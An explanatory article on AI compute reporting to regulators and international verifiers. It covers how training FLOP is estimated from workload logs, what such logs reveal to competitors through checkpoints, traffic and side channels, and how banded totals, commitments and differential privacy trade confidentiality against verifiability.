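# Confidentiality of AI workload logs and privacy-preserving compute reporting

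## What is a compute report, and why would its author want it kept confidential?

A compute report is a statement of how much computation an AI developer used over some period and, in fuller versions, what the developer used it for. It goes to someone outside the company, such as a government department, an auditor or, in some proposals, another state. "Compute" in this field means the amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as a single multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed.

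Governments care about a model's total training compute because it roughly indicates what the model can do. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, and because a large total costs millions of dollars, a rule based on it doesn't affect small firms and universities. Several governments have therefore adopted compute thresholds, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which extra duties apply. Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to use a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look, since compute does not track every risk and better algorithms can produce the same capability with less compute.

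A compute report could be a single line stating the total compute used. But an outsider would need records to check that total, and those records contain much more information than the total.

### One training run, worked through

Take a developer that trains a model on 50,000 accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, usually graphics processors, or GPUs). Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the run lasts 60 days, and the chips achieve on average 40% of their peak. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the standard formula, which multiplies training time, number of chips, peak speed and utilisation rate:

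50,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

The model has one trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It is dense, meaning that it uses all of its parameters to process each piece of input, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. A run of this size is large but plausible. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the database trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Based on the trend at the time, the institute expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

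Three of the four inputs are plain facts, but utilisation is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026), which describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan, reports an informal run of a standard training benchmark that reached between 35.9% and 41.2% of peak, depending on how many GPUs took part. With those two figures, the formula above gives a total of 9.3 × 10^25 or 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer could therefore report a total on either side of a 10^26 threshold without misstating any of the other three inputs.

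The word "utilisation" can also mislead. On the same Japanese cluster, the monitoring software showed a median GPU utilisation of 98.4% for jobs of 17 to 32 machines. That figure measures the share of time the chips were busy, and a busy chip can be working far below its peak. Putting 98.4% into the formula would give about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the example run, roughly two and a half times too much.

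A different method, based on the model's architecture, does not need a utilisation figure. Sevilla and colleagues count the operations that the model's design requires for one training example, triple them to allow for the learning step, and multiply by the number of examples and of passes over the data. The European Commission (2025) covers both hardware-based and architecture-based approaches in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The architecture-based approach is more exact when its inputs are right, but an outsider checking it would need the model's design and the amount of its training data, which are among the things a developer most wants to keep confidential.

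### What a workload log contains

The hardware-based method relies on records that data centres keep anyway. A workload log is a time-stamped record of what AI hardware did. Two kinds of software write most of it: the scheduler, which assigns chips to jobs, and the monitoring system, which collects telemetry (routine readings such as power, temperature and memory use). For the run above, an invented and much simplified extract might look like this:

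| Job | Chips | Start | End | Outcome | Power per chip | Network traffic per chip | Checkpoint writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| train-07a | 50,000 | 1 Mar 00:00 | 19 Mar 12:00 | chip fault | 640 W | 21 GB/s | 148 × 12 TB |
| eval-311 | 64 | 9 Mar 14:20 | 9 Mar 15:05 | finished | 290 W | 0.2 GB/s | none |
| train-07b | 50,000 | 19 Mar 13:00 | 12 Apr 01:00 | chip fault | 640 W | 21 GB/s | 188 × 12 TB |
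| train-07c | 50,000 | 12 Apr 02:00 | 30 Apr 02:00 | finished | 655 W | 21 GB/s | 144 × 12 TB |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model in mid-training, from which the run can restart after a fault. The small job, on a separate pool of chips, is a test of one such copy. The three large jobs add up to exactly 60 days. A regulator who cares only about a threshold might want none of this, and be content with:

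> Training compute, 1 March to 30 April: 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

or with the single word "above".

Real logs are much bigger than the extract. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs that five companies, including Lablup, ran together to train a language model. The monitoring system recorded about 751 metrics every 30 seconds, from chip temperature to network errors, and collected about 126 GB of data. Faults are also far more common than in the extract. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs.

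A few columns of such a log can reveal a lot about a project, even to someone who never sees its files or code. Lablup's engineers identified 523 checkpoints using only GPU utilisation and storage traffic. About every 2 hours and 13 minutes, the GPUs paused briefly while writes to storage jumped. Konishi and colleagues plotted only the number of jobs started each day, grouped by size, and the plot shows their project changing course. Large jobs fill the weeks from mid-January to early March 2025, while the team was doing the heavy training, and medium-sized jobs become more frequent from mid-February, as it turned to adapting the models to particular tasks. Someone with more skill can go further, towards estimating the size of the model and the amount of data used to train it, which is why a developer who would happily publish the one-line total may refuse to hand over the log.

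The log also contains less information than a verifier would like. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to run language models on a shared cluster, reports that the scheduler's database recorded utilisation and exit state for every user's jobs, but not which model ran, at what numerical precision or how fast. Only 903 of 500,000 jobs were recognisable as running a common kind of model-serving software. The researchers could have learned more from the users' job scripts, but chose not to look at them because they were privacy-sensitive.

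Honest records can also contain errors and gaps. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses data from a research cluster at MIT, including the scheduler's list of jobs and power readings taken every 100 milliseconds for each GPU in use. For part of the period, the two sets of timestamps were five hours apart. The power readings left out GPUs without a job, so the researchers had to assume 40 watts for each of those. A verifier who finds a discrepancy like this in a developer's log cannot tell at first whether it is a clock error or a hidden training run, and would naturally ask for more detail, which exposes more of the developer's activity.

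### Prover and verifier

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use two terms from computer security: the prover, who runs the hardware and makes the claim, and the verifier, who checks it. They give the verifier two broad tasks, which are to check whether the declared uses of compute are what the prover says they are, and to find out whether there are undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A report is complete if it covers all the compute it should. Completeness is generally harder to establish than accuracy, because the verifier has to rule out uses it has never seen.

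What the two sides fear depends on who they are, and three settings cover most of the proposals.

In the mildest case, the verifier is a domestic regulator. The law entitles it to request information, penalizes false answers and requires it to keep secrets. The prover worries that its information could get out through a hacked server, a freedom-of-information request or an official who later takes a job with a competitor, or that another ministry could find a new use for it. It does not expect the regulator itself to steal anything. The regulator worries that the prover will understate a figure to stay just under the threshold, and it may lack the staff to notice.

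An outside auditor has no such powers, only a contract. The prover worries that the same firm also audits its competitors, and that suing after a leak would not restore secrecy. The auditor worries that its client will show it only selected records, and that it will endorse a conclusion that later turns out to be false. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists such audits among the available options and notes that they "require some access and trust."

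Rival states lack that trust. Each assumes that the other will spy, and each is both prover and verifier. As prover, a state fears that the inspection is a cover for espionage, and even the one-line total may be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" that is sharpest where basic facts, such as a data centre's location or capacity, could reveal other strategic information. As verifier, a state fears a forged log or a secret cluster, produced by a government with the resources to do it well. Baker and colleagues note that avoiding leaks has historically been politically crucial in international verification, especially leaks that endanger security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets.

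In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) address both sets of fears in their requirements for a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device must prevent the prover from hiding significant amounts of information in the traffic, and prevent the verifier from extracting the prover's proprietary information. The verifier therefore receives only hashes, and the prover can watch every bit sent to the verifier.

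### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from an input of any length. The same input always gives the same hash, and the slightest change to the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the input from its hash or to find two inputs with the same hash. In an invented example with shortened hashes, the record "train-07, 50,000 chips, 60 days" might have the hash 8c1f…e2, and changing 60 to 61 might change the hash to 47d0…9b.

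A developer can commit to a record by handing over only its hash, but this doesn't keep a short record secret, because a verifier who knows the format can guess its contents. With 100,000 possible chip counts and 365 possible durations, there are only 36.5 million candidates, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all within a minute or so and find the match.

The remedy is a salt, a long random string that the developer adds to the record before hashing it. Nobody can guess the salt, so nobody can test guesses about the record. The resulting hash is called a commitment. Suppose the developer gives it to the verifier on 1 May, and in September the verifier issues a challenge, a demand to see the record. The developer hands over the record and the salt, and the verifier hashes them together and compares the result with the hash from May. If the two match, the developer has not altered the record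 since May. The verifier learns nothing about the record's contents until September. A tree of such hashes, called a Merkle tree, can commit the developer to a whole log with one short string.

A commitment to a log proves that the log has not changed, but not that it was true to begin with.

A digital signature lets a reader check where a record came from. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed the record and that nobody has edited it since. If the company holds the private key, the signature shows only that the company vouches for the record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses putting the key in the chip, next to a meter that counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity, so that a verifier can confirm that the readings came from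 that device.

### Why a check at start-up does not settle the total

Many recent AI chips can already sign a statement about their own software, known as an attestation. The verifier sends a random number so that the prover cannot replay an old answer. The hardware combines this number with a hash of the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that can be traced back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. On an NVIDIA GPU, the report identifies the firmware and the driver, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the equivalent AMD technology, points out that without such evidence, whoever runs the machine could load a different program and claim it was the agreed one.

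This is useful, but it applies only to one moment. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that attestation certifies what software is installed and "offers no guarantee over what the device subsequently computes." In the example run, all 50,000 chips attest to the approved training software on 1 March. If the developer stops after six days, it has used about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. If it continues for sixty, it has used ten times that and passed a 10^26 threshold, but the 1 March attestation is the same.

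The same work on edge devices describes a stronger variant, proof of execution, in which the device attests that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. This covers only one run of one function, but a total has to include every run. The verifier therefore needs a record of the whole period, such as an hourly counter reading from each chip, signed and numbered so that a missing hour shows. Existing hardware partly supports this. An AMD attestation report can include data chosen by the running software, so a fresh report could in principle attest to a fresh reading. The verifier would still be relying on the software that does the counting, and on the prover having connected all its chips. A developer could send a flawless series of readings from 50,000 chips while keeping another 10,000 in an undeclared building.

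## What can an outsider learn about a model from its workload records?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that badly scoped monitoring of AI workloads could threaten commercially sensitive information. People who raise this objection usually worry about revealing the model's architecture, the amount of data used to train it, and the direction of the developer's research. An outsider with an ordinary log can often work out a model's size, estimate how much data the developer used, and follow the course of the project. Learning the architecture in detail takes finer measurements than most logs contain. Researchers have recovered only parts of models' weights (the final values of their parameters) from physical measurements, and mostly from small models.

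### From checkpoint size to training data

Each checkpoint in the example log takes up 12 TB. An outsider needs to know what the developer saves to convert that into a number of parameters. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of six months of jobs at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the usual memory needs as 2 bytes per parameter for the weights and 12 bytes for the optimizer state, which the training algorithm keeps to decide how far to adjust each parameter. The optimizer state normally includes a more precise copy of the weights, so a developer can restart a run from it alone. At 12 bytes per parameter, 12 TB means a trillion parameters. Someone who wrongly assumed that the file held only 2-byte weights would get six trillion.

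The copies of a model that a developer makes for testing or for serving customers allow a more accurate estimate of its parameter count, because they don't include the optimizer state. Such a copy of the example model takes 2 TB, which at 2 bytes per parameter gives 10^12 parameters.

For a dense model, a common rule of thumb connects the parameters to the data:

C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, so the total is 6. For the example run:

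T ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or about 17 trillion tokens

An outsider who knows a model's total training compute and the size of its saved file can work out the scale of its training data, which many developers of leading models keep confidential. Neither figure looks sensitive by itself, because developers report the compute total under threshold rules and the file size looks like a routine storage detail.

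An outsider who had only the chip count and the dates would have to guess the utilisation. Using the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives for large runs, they would estimate 13 to 22 trillion tokens, which is still narrow enough to be useful to a competitor.

Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, can be used to test the rule that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites 16,384 H100 chips and 54 days for its training. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation the total is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rule gives 12.6 trillion tokens. Meta reported 15.6 trillion, so the estimate is about a fifth too low, perhaps because the 54 days don't cover the whole run.

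The rule works much less well for other kinds of training. A mixture-of-experts model's checkpoint includes all its parameters, but each token uses only some of them. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token, so applying the rule to its file size would underestimate the training data by a factor of 18. Logs don't normally record which kind of model is running.

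The rule also counts every token the model processed, whatever its origin. A developer that went through 3.5 trillion tokens five times gets about the same count as one that went through 17 trillion once. If the data is synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it, the count may be right but a poor guide to how much text the developer gathered. If the reported total also includes the compute used to write the synthetic text, the count will be too high.

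Reinforcement learning makes it hardest to estimate the amount of training data from compute. The model generates answers, receives a score for each, and learns from the scores. Generating a token takes only the prediction step's 2 FLOP per parameter, and the developer may discard many of the answers. If all 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP of the example run had gone into generation, the model would have produced about 52 trillion tokens, none of which the developer would have collected. An outsider can't convert a combined total for ordinary training and reinforcement learning into an amount of data without knowing the split.

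### Chip count, traffic and step time

An outsider can learn more from a chip count about a developer's budget than about its model. *L4* (2025), a study of failures in language-model training, covers jobs that averaged 72.8 billion parameters on 941 accelerators, or about 77 million parameters per chip. The example run has 20 million per chip. A developer can spread the same model over more chips to finish sooner, so an outsider can't determine the model's size from the chip count alone.

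An outsider can learn more from network records. Huawei Cloud rents out machines for training and can't see its customers' code or settings, but its network switches record which machines exchange data, when and how much. Working with Huawei Cloud, Jiang and colleagues used one minute of these records from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs to identify 19 separate training jobs, and checked the result with the teams running them.

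They then worked out how each job divided its work. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model, process different data, and synchronise at the end of every step. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model and pass results along. For five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, the researchers correctly classified every connection as data-parallel or pipeline-parallel from one minute of traffic. Their reconstructed timeline of a 1,024-GPU job differed from the readings of an ordinary profiling tool by less than 0.3%.

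This is impressive, but it mostly exposes engineering choices. An outsider could infer that a model has at least as many layers as its pipeline has stages, but not what the layers do. The switch data also excludes all traffic inside a machine, and the method requires knowing the cluster's layout. The example log contains only one average, 21 GB/s per chip, which is not enough to repeat the analysis.

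Step time is the time the cluster takes to process one batch of data and update the parameters. If a step in the example run takes 5 seconds and the cluster performs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, each step uses about 10^20 FLOP. The rule then gives about 17 million tokens per batch. Batch size is a setting that developers tune. If step time suddenly changed halfway through a run on the same chips, an outsider could tell that the developer had changed something, though not what.

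Ordinary monitoring would usually be too infrequent to show a 5-second step. The Shanghai laboratory, for instance, recorded its hardware readings every 15 seconds. To compare two versions of their training software on a model with 123 billion parameters, its engineers had to take readings every millisecond.

### The order of jobs and the failures

The sequence of jobs best supports the claim about research direction. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, the scheduler's records at Shanghai included each job's start and end times, final status, requested hardware and working directory. The researchers sorted the jobs into types using the division that ran them and details such as their names. On one of the two clusters, pretraining (the main training stage) made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of GPU time, while evaluations made up 92.9% of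 jobs and used 0.8%. The other cluster also ran jobs for fine-tuning and for multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. A competitor with this table in 2023 would have learned that the laboratory was working on multimodal models and how much of its hardware it was using for them.

The researchers were insiders, though, and they had the job names. Job and directory names are free text that engineers write for their colleagues, so they can reveal more than any number in the log. They are also easy to remove. Without them, an outsider may learn little about what a job was running, since the scheduler records in *OmniPilot* rarely showed it. An outsider could still see the size and timing of each job, which was enough to show the broad phases of the Japanese project described earlier.

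An outsider who only counts failed runs will learn mostly about the reliability of the data centre. About 40% of the jobs at Shanghai failed, and the jobs that finished used only 20–30% of the GPU resources. Most failures had nothing to do with research ideas. The most common causes included programming mistakes such as type errors and missing files, while infrastructure faults accounted for more than 82% of the GPU time of failed jobs. *L4* reports that 74.1% of the failures it studied came in the repetitive main phase of training, where hardware faults are a constant problem.

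The details of a particular run can reveal more. The Shanghai researchers used logs to reconstruct the history of two training runs from the time of each restart and the step numbers at which it began and ended. The first run, of a model with 104 billion parameters, lost a lot of progress because restarts went back to old checkpoints. The second, a month later, trained a model with 123 billion parameters and went more smoothly because the team saved checkpoints more often and had learned to stop jobs without losing work. A competitor could learn from these logs that the team had planned a larger model and was getting better at training.

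Developers also restart a run when its loss, the measure of the model's errors, jumps and doesn't recover. In a log this could look like a cancelled job with no hardware fault, followed by a new job that starts from an older checkpoint. A competitor may learn from an abandoned series of medium-sized runs which idea isn't worth paying to try, and trade-secret law can protect that kind of knowledge too.

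### Power, heat and electromagnetic emissions

Telemetry could also reveal a model's architecture through a side channel, a physical by-product of computing, such as power use, heat or radio emissions, from which somebody can infer what a computer is doing. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested whether power and temperature readings can identify transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots. They read the sensors of an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, about seven times a second with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, which needs no special privileges. They made a hundred two-minute recordings of each model and trained a classifier on them.

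The classifier named the right family 89% of the time on average across eight public language models from four families. Within two of the families, it always identified the number of layers, or of attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer). On nine models that the researchers built, it always identified the number of heads, and it identified the number of layers in at least 96% of cases. Family accuracy stayed at about 89% when other programs were running on the same GPU.

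The 100% figures are less alarming than they sound because the tests were narrow. One of the two model families contained four models and the other only two, so the classifier had only two layer counts to choose from in the smaller family. The largest models had about 3 billion parameters, and the example model has over three hundred times as many. Each model ran on one GPU, and the researchers recorded only inference (the use of a finished model), not training. A developer's unreleased model may also have a design that isn't on the classifier's list.

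Whether a real log would support such an attack depends on how often it records. Energon's two-minute recordings contained about 840 readings, while the Lablup cluster's 30-second interval would yield only four in the same time. But the MIT power data mentioned earlier was sampled more often than Energon's, so some clusters do keep logs this detailed. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry for security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing. That advice is awkward for compute reporting, because a verifier would want the same readings.

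*NVBleed* (2025) comes closer to studying training. It identified programs from the leakage on one link between GPUs while a job ran on two, four or eight of them. The neural networks were tiny and learned to recognise handwritten digits, and one variant of the attack worked only with the GPU's performance counters switched on.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys the wider field. In one of the older results, an attacker sharing a processor with VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, cut the number of possible architectures from 5.4 × 10^12 to 16. But most of the work concerns image-recognition networks, and the survey describes transformers as largely unexplored. Many of the attacks also need a program on the same machine or a probe next to the chip, which a person reading a log doesn't have.

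### Why weights are much harder to recover

Stealing the weights would be worse than learning the architecture, since a thief could then run the model. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tried to recover weights from electromagnetic emissions. With a probe beside the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, they extracted parameters from a two-layer network. They also aimed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran a version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters, and could tell from the recordings how many tokens the model had generated.

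Horvath and colleagues could detect signs of individual weights from a metre away, through glass. In that test, they assumed they already knew seven weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top. They say that the attack isn't practical from a distance yet and that recovering every layer of a model remains a hard problem. Metal shielding would block the attack from a distance.

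Three of the same researchers later co-wrote a more sceptical paper, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which argues that earlier work had treated a model too much like a cipher, whose secret key an attacker can recover by matching guesses against power readings. In simulations with noise-free measurements, an eavesdropper needed fewer than ten recordings to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher. Making a working approximate copy of an image-recognition network took 5,000 recordings at 8 layers and 20,000 at 11 layers. At 21 layers, 200,000 recordings weren't enough, and the analysis cost more than $5,000.

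The simulated attack did far worse with realistic noise. Given 12.24 million recordings, it exactly recovered 33.9% of the weights in a network's first layer and 1.74% in the second.

Qaiss and colleagues give two reasons. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so several candidate weights can produce the same stored number. The data passing through a network also becomes less varied in deeper layers, which gives an attacker less to compare. The researchers think their techniques are unlikely to scale to models as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

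The paper does not rule out weight theft. It studies one family of attacks, and it finds that an approximate copy takes far fewer recordings than an exact one. An attacker who has only the early layers also needs less data to train the rest. But the paper does weaken the worry about logs. Horvath and colleagues sampled emissions 20 billion times a second in their close-range test, and a log with a reading every 15 seconds contains nothing comparable. The danger is more relevant to proposals that would let a foreign inspector bring measuring equipment into a data centre.

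### How much the secrecy is worth

Some developers already publish most of this information. Meta and DeepSeek have published the architecture and weights of major models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory released its models, training software and job traces. For a finished open model, a competitor would learn little from a log beyond what it could download.

Companies that keep their models closed have more to lose, but their secrets can leak in ways other than through logs. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite research that extracted a layer from models behind ChatGPT using only the interface OpenAI offers to customers. Engineers change employers, and someone who helped design a model remembers far more about its architecture than anyone could infer from its power use. Developers who rent their chips also already let the cloud provider see much of what the log would contain. *Governing Through the Cloud*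 (2024) argues that cloud providers can probably tell from the data they already have how much compute a customer used and for what kind of work. It adds that checking the particular code or training data is largely impossible without looking at confidential material. So even a detailed log would not reveal the contents of the data or the training methods, which may well be worth more than the token count.

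The case for secrecy is strongest for models that nobody outside the company has heard of. Once a model is on sale, outsiders such as Epoch AI can estimate its compute, and rivals can test it. Before that, a log might be their only source. A competitor that saw the 50,000-chip job start on 1 March would know about the model at least two months before its release, and might see from the abandoned runs which designs had failed. A regulator's monthly file would also stay current, whereas an engineer who leaves can pass on plans only up to the day of departure. Much of this information becomes less valuable with time, so a developer could probably accept far more disclosure about last year's runs than about this month's.

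## How coarse can a compute report be and still be useful?

An aggregate report gives totals or bands for a period without listing individual jobs. Its designers have to decide whether to give exact totals or bands, report for each training run or the whole firm, report monthly or yearly, and separate training from inference.

Suppose the developer in the running example has to report its compute for a full year. Besides the 60-day run, it used 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP on smaller training runs and 9.0 × 10^25 on answering customers' requests, which brings its total to 2.2 × 10^26. The regulator wants to know whether any single run passed 10^26 FLOP. The table compares five hypothetical reports.

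| Report | Contents | Did any run pass 10^26 FLOP? | What a competitor learns from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per run, exact | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes | The amount of training data, if it also knows the size of the model's file |
| Per run, band | 10^26 to 10^27 | Yes | That a run of this scale took place |
| Per firm, yearly | 2.2 × 10^26 | Unclear | Roughly what the firm spends on compute |
| Per firm, yearly, split | Training 1.3 × 10^26, inference 9.0 × 10^25 | Unclear | How much use customers make of its models |
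| Per firm, monthly, training only | February 0.2, March 5.6, April 5.2, May 0.2 (× 10^25) | Probably | When the big run began and ended |

Reporting a band instead of an exact total protects the developer well and withholds very little that the regulator needs, as long as one edge of the band sits on the threshold. A competitor who knows the model's size can use the exact total to estimate about 17 trillion training tokens, but the band narrows the estimate only to between 17 and 167 trillion. However, the regulator can't tell from the band who is close to the threshold. Runs of 1.1 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP fall into the same band, though the larger one deserves a much closer look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal that would help, in which cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold,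 without looking at the customer's code or data.

A total for the whole firm is useful mainly for ruling firms out. If a firm used less than 10^26 FLOP in all, none of its runs can have exceeded that threshold, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the firm was doing. But any developer large enough to interest the regulator will probably have a total above the threshold, which doesn't show whether any single run exceeded it. For example, the 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of training in the table could be one run or thirteen runs of 10^25.

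A cloud provider's total for a customer also misses whatever that customer did elsewhere. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to split its next model across more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold, and few providers are big enough. This is a good answer for a model of 10^27 FLOP, but not for the example run, which is only 4% over the threshold.

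Monthly figures give the regulator timely information but also show competitors when the developer trains its models. With yearly figures, the regulator would learn in January about a model that finished training the previous April and may have been on sale since the summer. A rule could require yearly totals plus a one-line notice as soon as a run passes the threshold. The developer would then reveal one date instead of a month-by-month record.

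Reporting training and inference compute separately exposes a firm's sales. If a trillion-parameter model did all the inference in the table, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, it handled about 45 trillion tokens. A competitor could multiply that by the firm's published prices to roughly estimate its revenue. A regulator can use the split to gauge how widely the firm has deployed its models, and a government would need it to cap training but not use.

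The split between training and inference also depends on how the two are defined. Generating answers for reinforcement learning takes the same arithmetic as serving customers, so a developer could report that work as either. Unless the rule specifies which is right, the developer could move a large amount of compute from one category to the other without stating anything false.

### One sensitive figure decides the example

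Whether the example run crosses the threshold depends on utilisation. The total is about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and about 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%, and it reaches the threshold at 38.6%. A regulator who knows only the chip count and the dates can't tell whether the developer has to comply with the rule.

Developers have reason to keep their utilisation private, because it shows how well their engineers keep the chips working and so how much each FLOP costs them. Anyone who knows the chip count and the dates can calculate utilisation from an exact total by dividing 1.04 × 10^26 by the chips' theoretical maximum of 2.59 × 10^26, which gives 40%. If the developer reports only the band, the same person learns only that utilisation was above 38.6%.

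The regulator doesn't always need to know the utilisation rate. Even at full speed, these 50,000 chips would take 23 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the dates alone are enough to show that a shorter run stayed below that total. For longer runs, a rule could assume a fixed rate, such as 50%, and let a developer that achieved less prove it by revealing its measurements. The developer would then decide whether keeping its utilisation secret was worth the extra duties.

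*Governing Through the Cloud* similarly distinguishes theoretical estimates, which multiply rented chips by time and an assumed utilisation, from empirical ones, which use readings such as operation counts, memory traffic or power. Billing records are enough for a theoretical estimate, but only a rough one. The paper says that a customer would need around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP. By the standard formula, those chips would reach about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time and would pass the threshold after about 57 days. The gap between these two totals is far bigger than the gap between the example run and the threshold.

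A report also has to say which operations count. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the example run had repeated work in the same proportion, the 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP its chips performed would be only about 6.9 × 10^25 when counted from the model's design, and two honest people could put the run on different sides of the threshold.

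### Subtracting one report from another

A developer that reports only totals can still expose a single run if two of its totals overlap. Suppose the example developer tells one agency that it used 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP for training over the year, and tells another that its runs below the threshold that year came to 2.6 × 10^25. Anyone who has both reports can subtract to get 1.04 × 10^26, the exact size of the one large run.

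Rolling totals have the same weakness. If a firm reports its compute for the past twelve months at the end of every month, the change from one report to the next equals the newest month's compute minus that of the month that dropped out. Someone who knows last year's monthly figures can therefore work out this year's, which the firm was trying to avoid revealing.

Statistics offices have long dealt with this problem, because a count of one or two people in a table can identify them. *iLBA* (2026), which describes software for publishing tables of counts, gives an example in which five small cells add up to 6 and the larger cells add up to 1,320. If an office blurred each small cell but published the exact total of 1,326, readers could subtract the larger cells to find the sum of the small ones. The software therefore blurs that sum too, so that the published value is either zero or at least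 a set minimum.

Confidentiality is harder to protect in compute reporting than in a census because there are so few firms. If a government published the combined training compute of three developers, any two could pool their own figures and work out the third's. A developer worried that others could subtract one published figure from another would want every agency to use the same periods and categories, which requires agencies, and possibly countries, to coordinate. Reporting in bands is a simpler protection, because subtracting "10^25 to 10^26" from "10^26 to 10^27" leaves a range from nothing to almost 10^27, which is too wide to be much use.

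### Why random noise hides too much

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical defence against subtraction. The reporter publishes the total plus a random error. The report is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if adding or removing any one contribution changes the probability of every possible published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A larger ε means weaker protection. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so someone reading the report can't be confident that any particular contribution is in it.

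The usual method draws the error from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero, with a scale of

b = Δ ÷ ε

where Δ is the largest amount that one contribution can add to the total. The scale is also the average size of the error. To hide whether a run of 10^26 FLOP took place at ε = 1, the error must therefore average 10^26 FLOP, as much as the run itself.

An error of that size makes the report useless to a regulator. The example run's published total would fall below 10^26, on the wrong side of the threshold, about 48% of the time. It would be negative about 18% of the time, and a firm that had trained nothing would appear to be over the threshold just as often. Raising ε to 10 cuts the average error to 10^25, but the published total would still be on the wrong side about a third of the time, and the protection would be almost meaningless, since e^10 is about 22,000.

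Differential privacy adds noise to hide any single contribution, so it works well when nobody cares about individual contributors. A regulator, however, wants to know whether one particular run took place. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that limits how much each contribution can add to a sum before adding the noise. Such a limit would defeat the purpose of reporting against a compute threshold. If no run could count for more than 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would count for a tenth of its size, and the report would understate the largest runs the most.

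Noise has two plausible uses here. A government could publish a national total of 10^28 FLOP with an average error of 10^26, or 1%, without exposing any single run of 10^26 FLOP. A developer could also use noise to hide its smaller projects, including the abandoned experiments that competitors would most like to know about, while leaving its big run visible. With Δ set at 10^24 FLOP, about what a thousand chips do in a month, the noise would hide the presence of any experiment up to that size, and the example run's total would fall on the wrong side of the threshold less than 1% of the time.

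A developer who draws the random noise alone can keep drawing until a convenient value comes up. If the regulator draws it, the regulator has to see the exact total first, so the noise protects the developer only against later readers of the report.

### Can a verifier tell training from other work?

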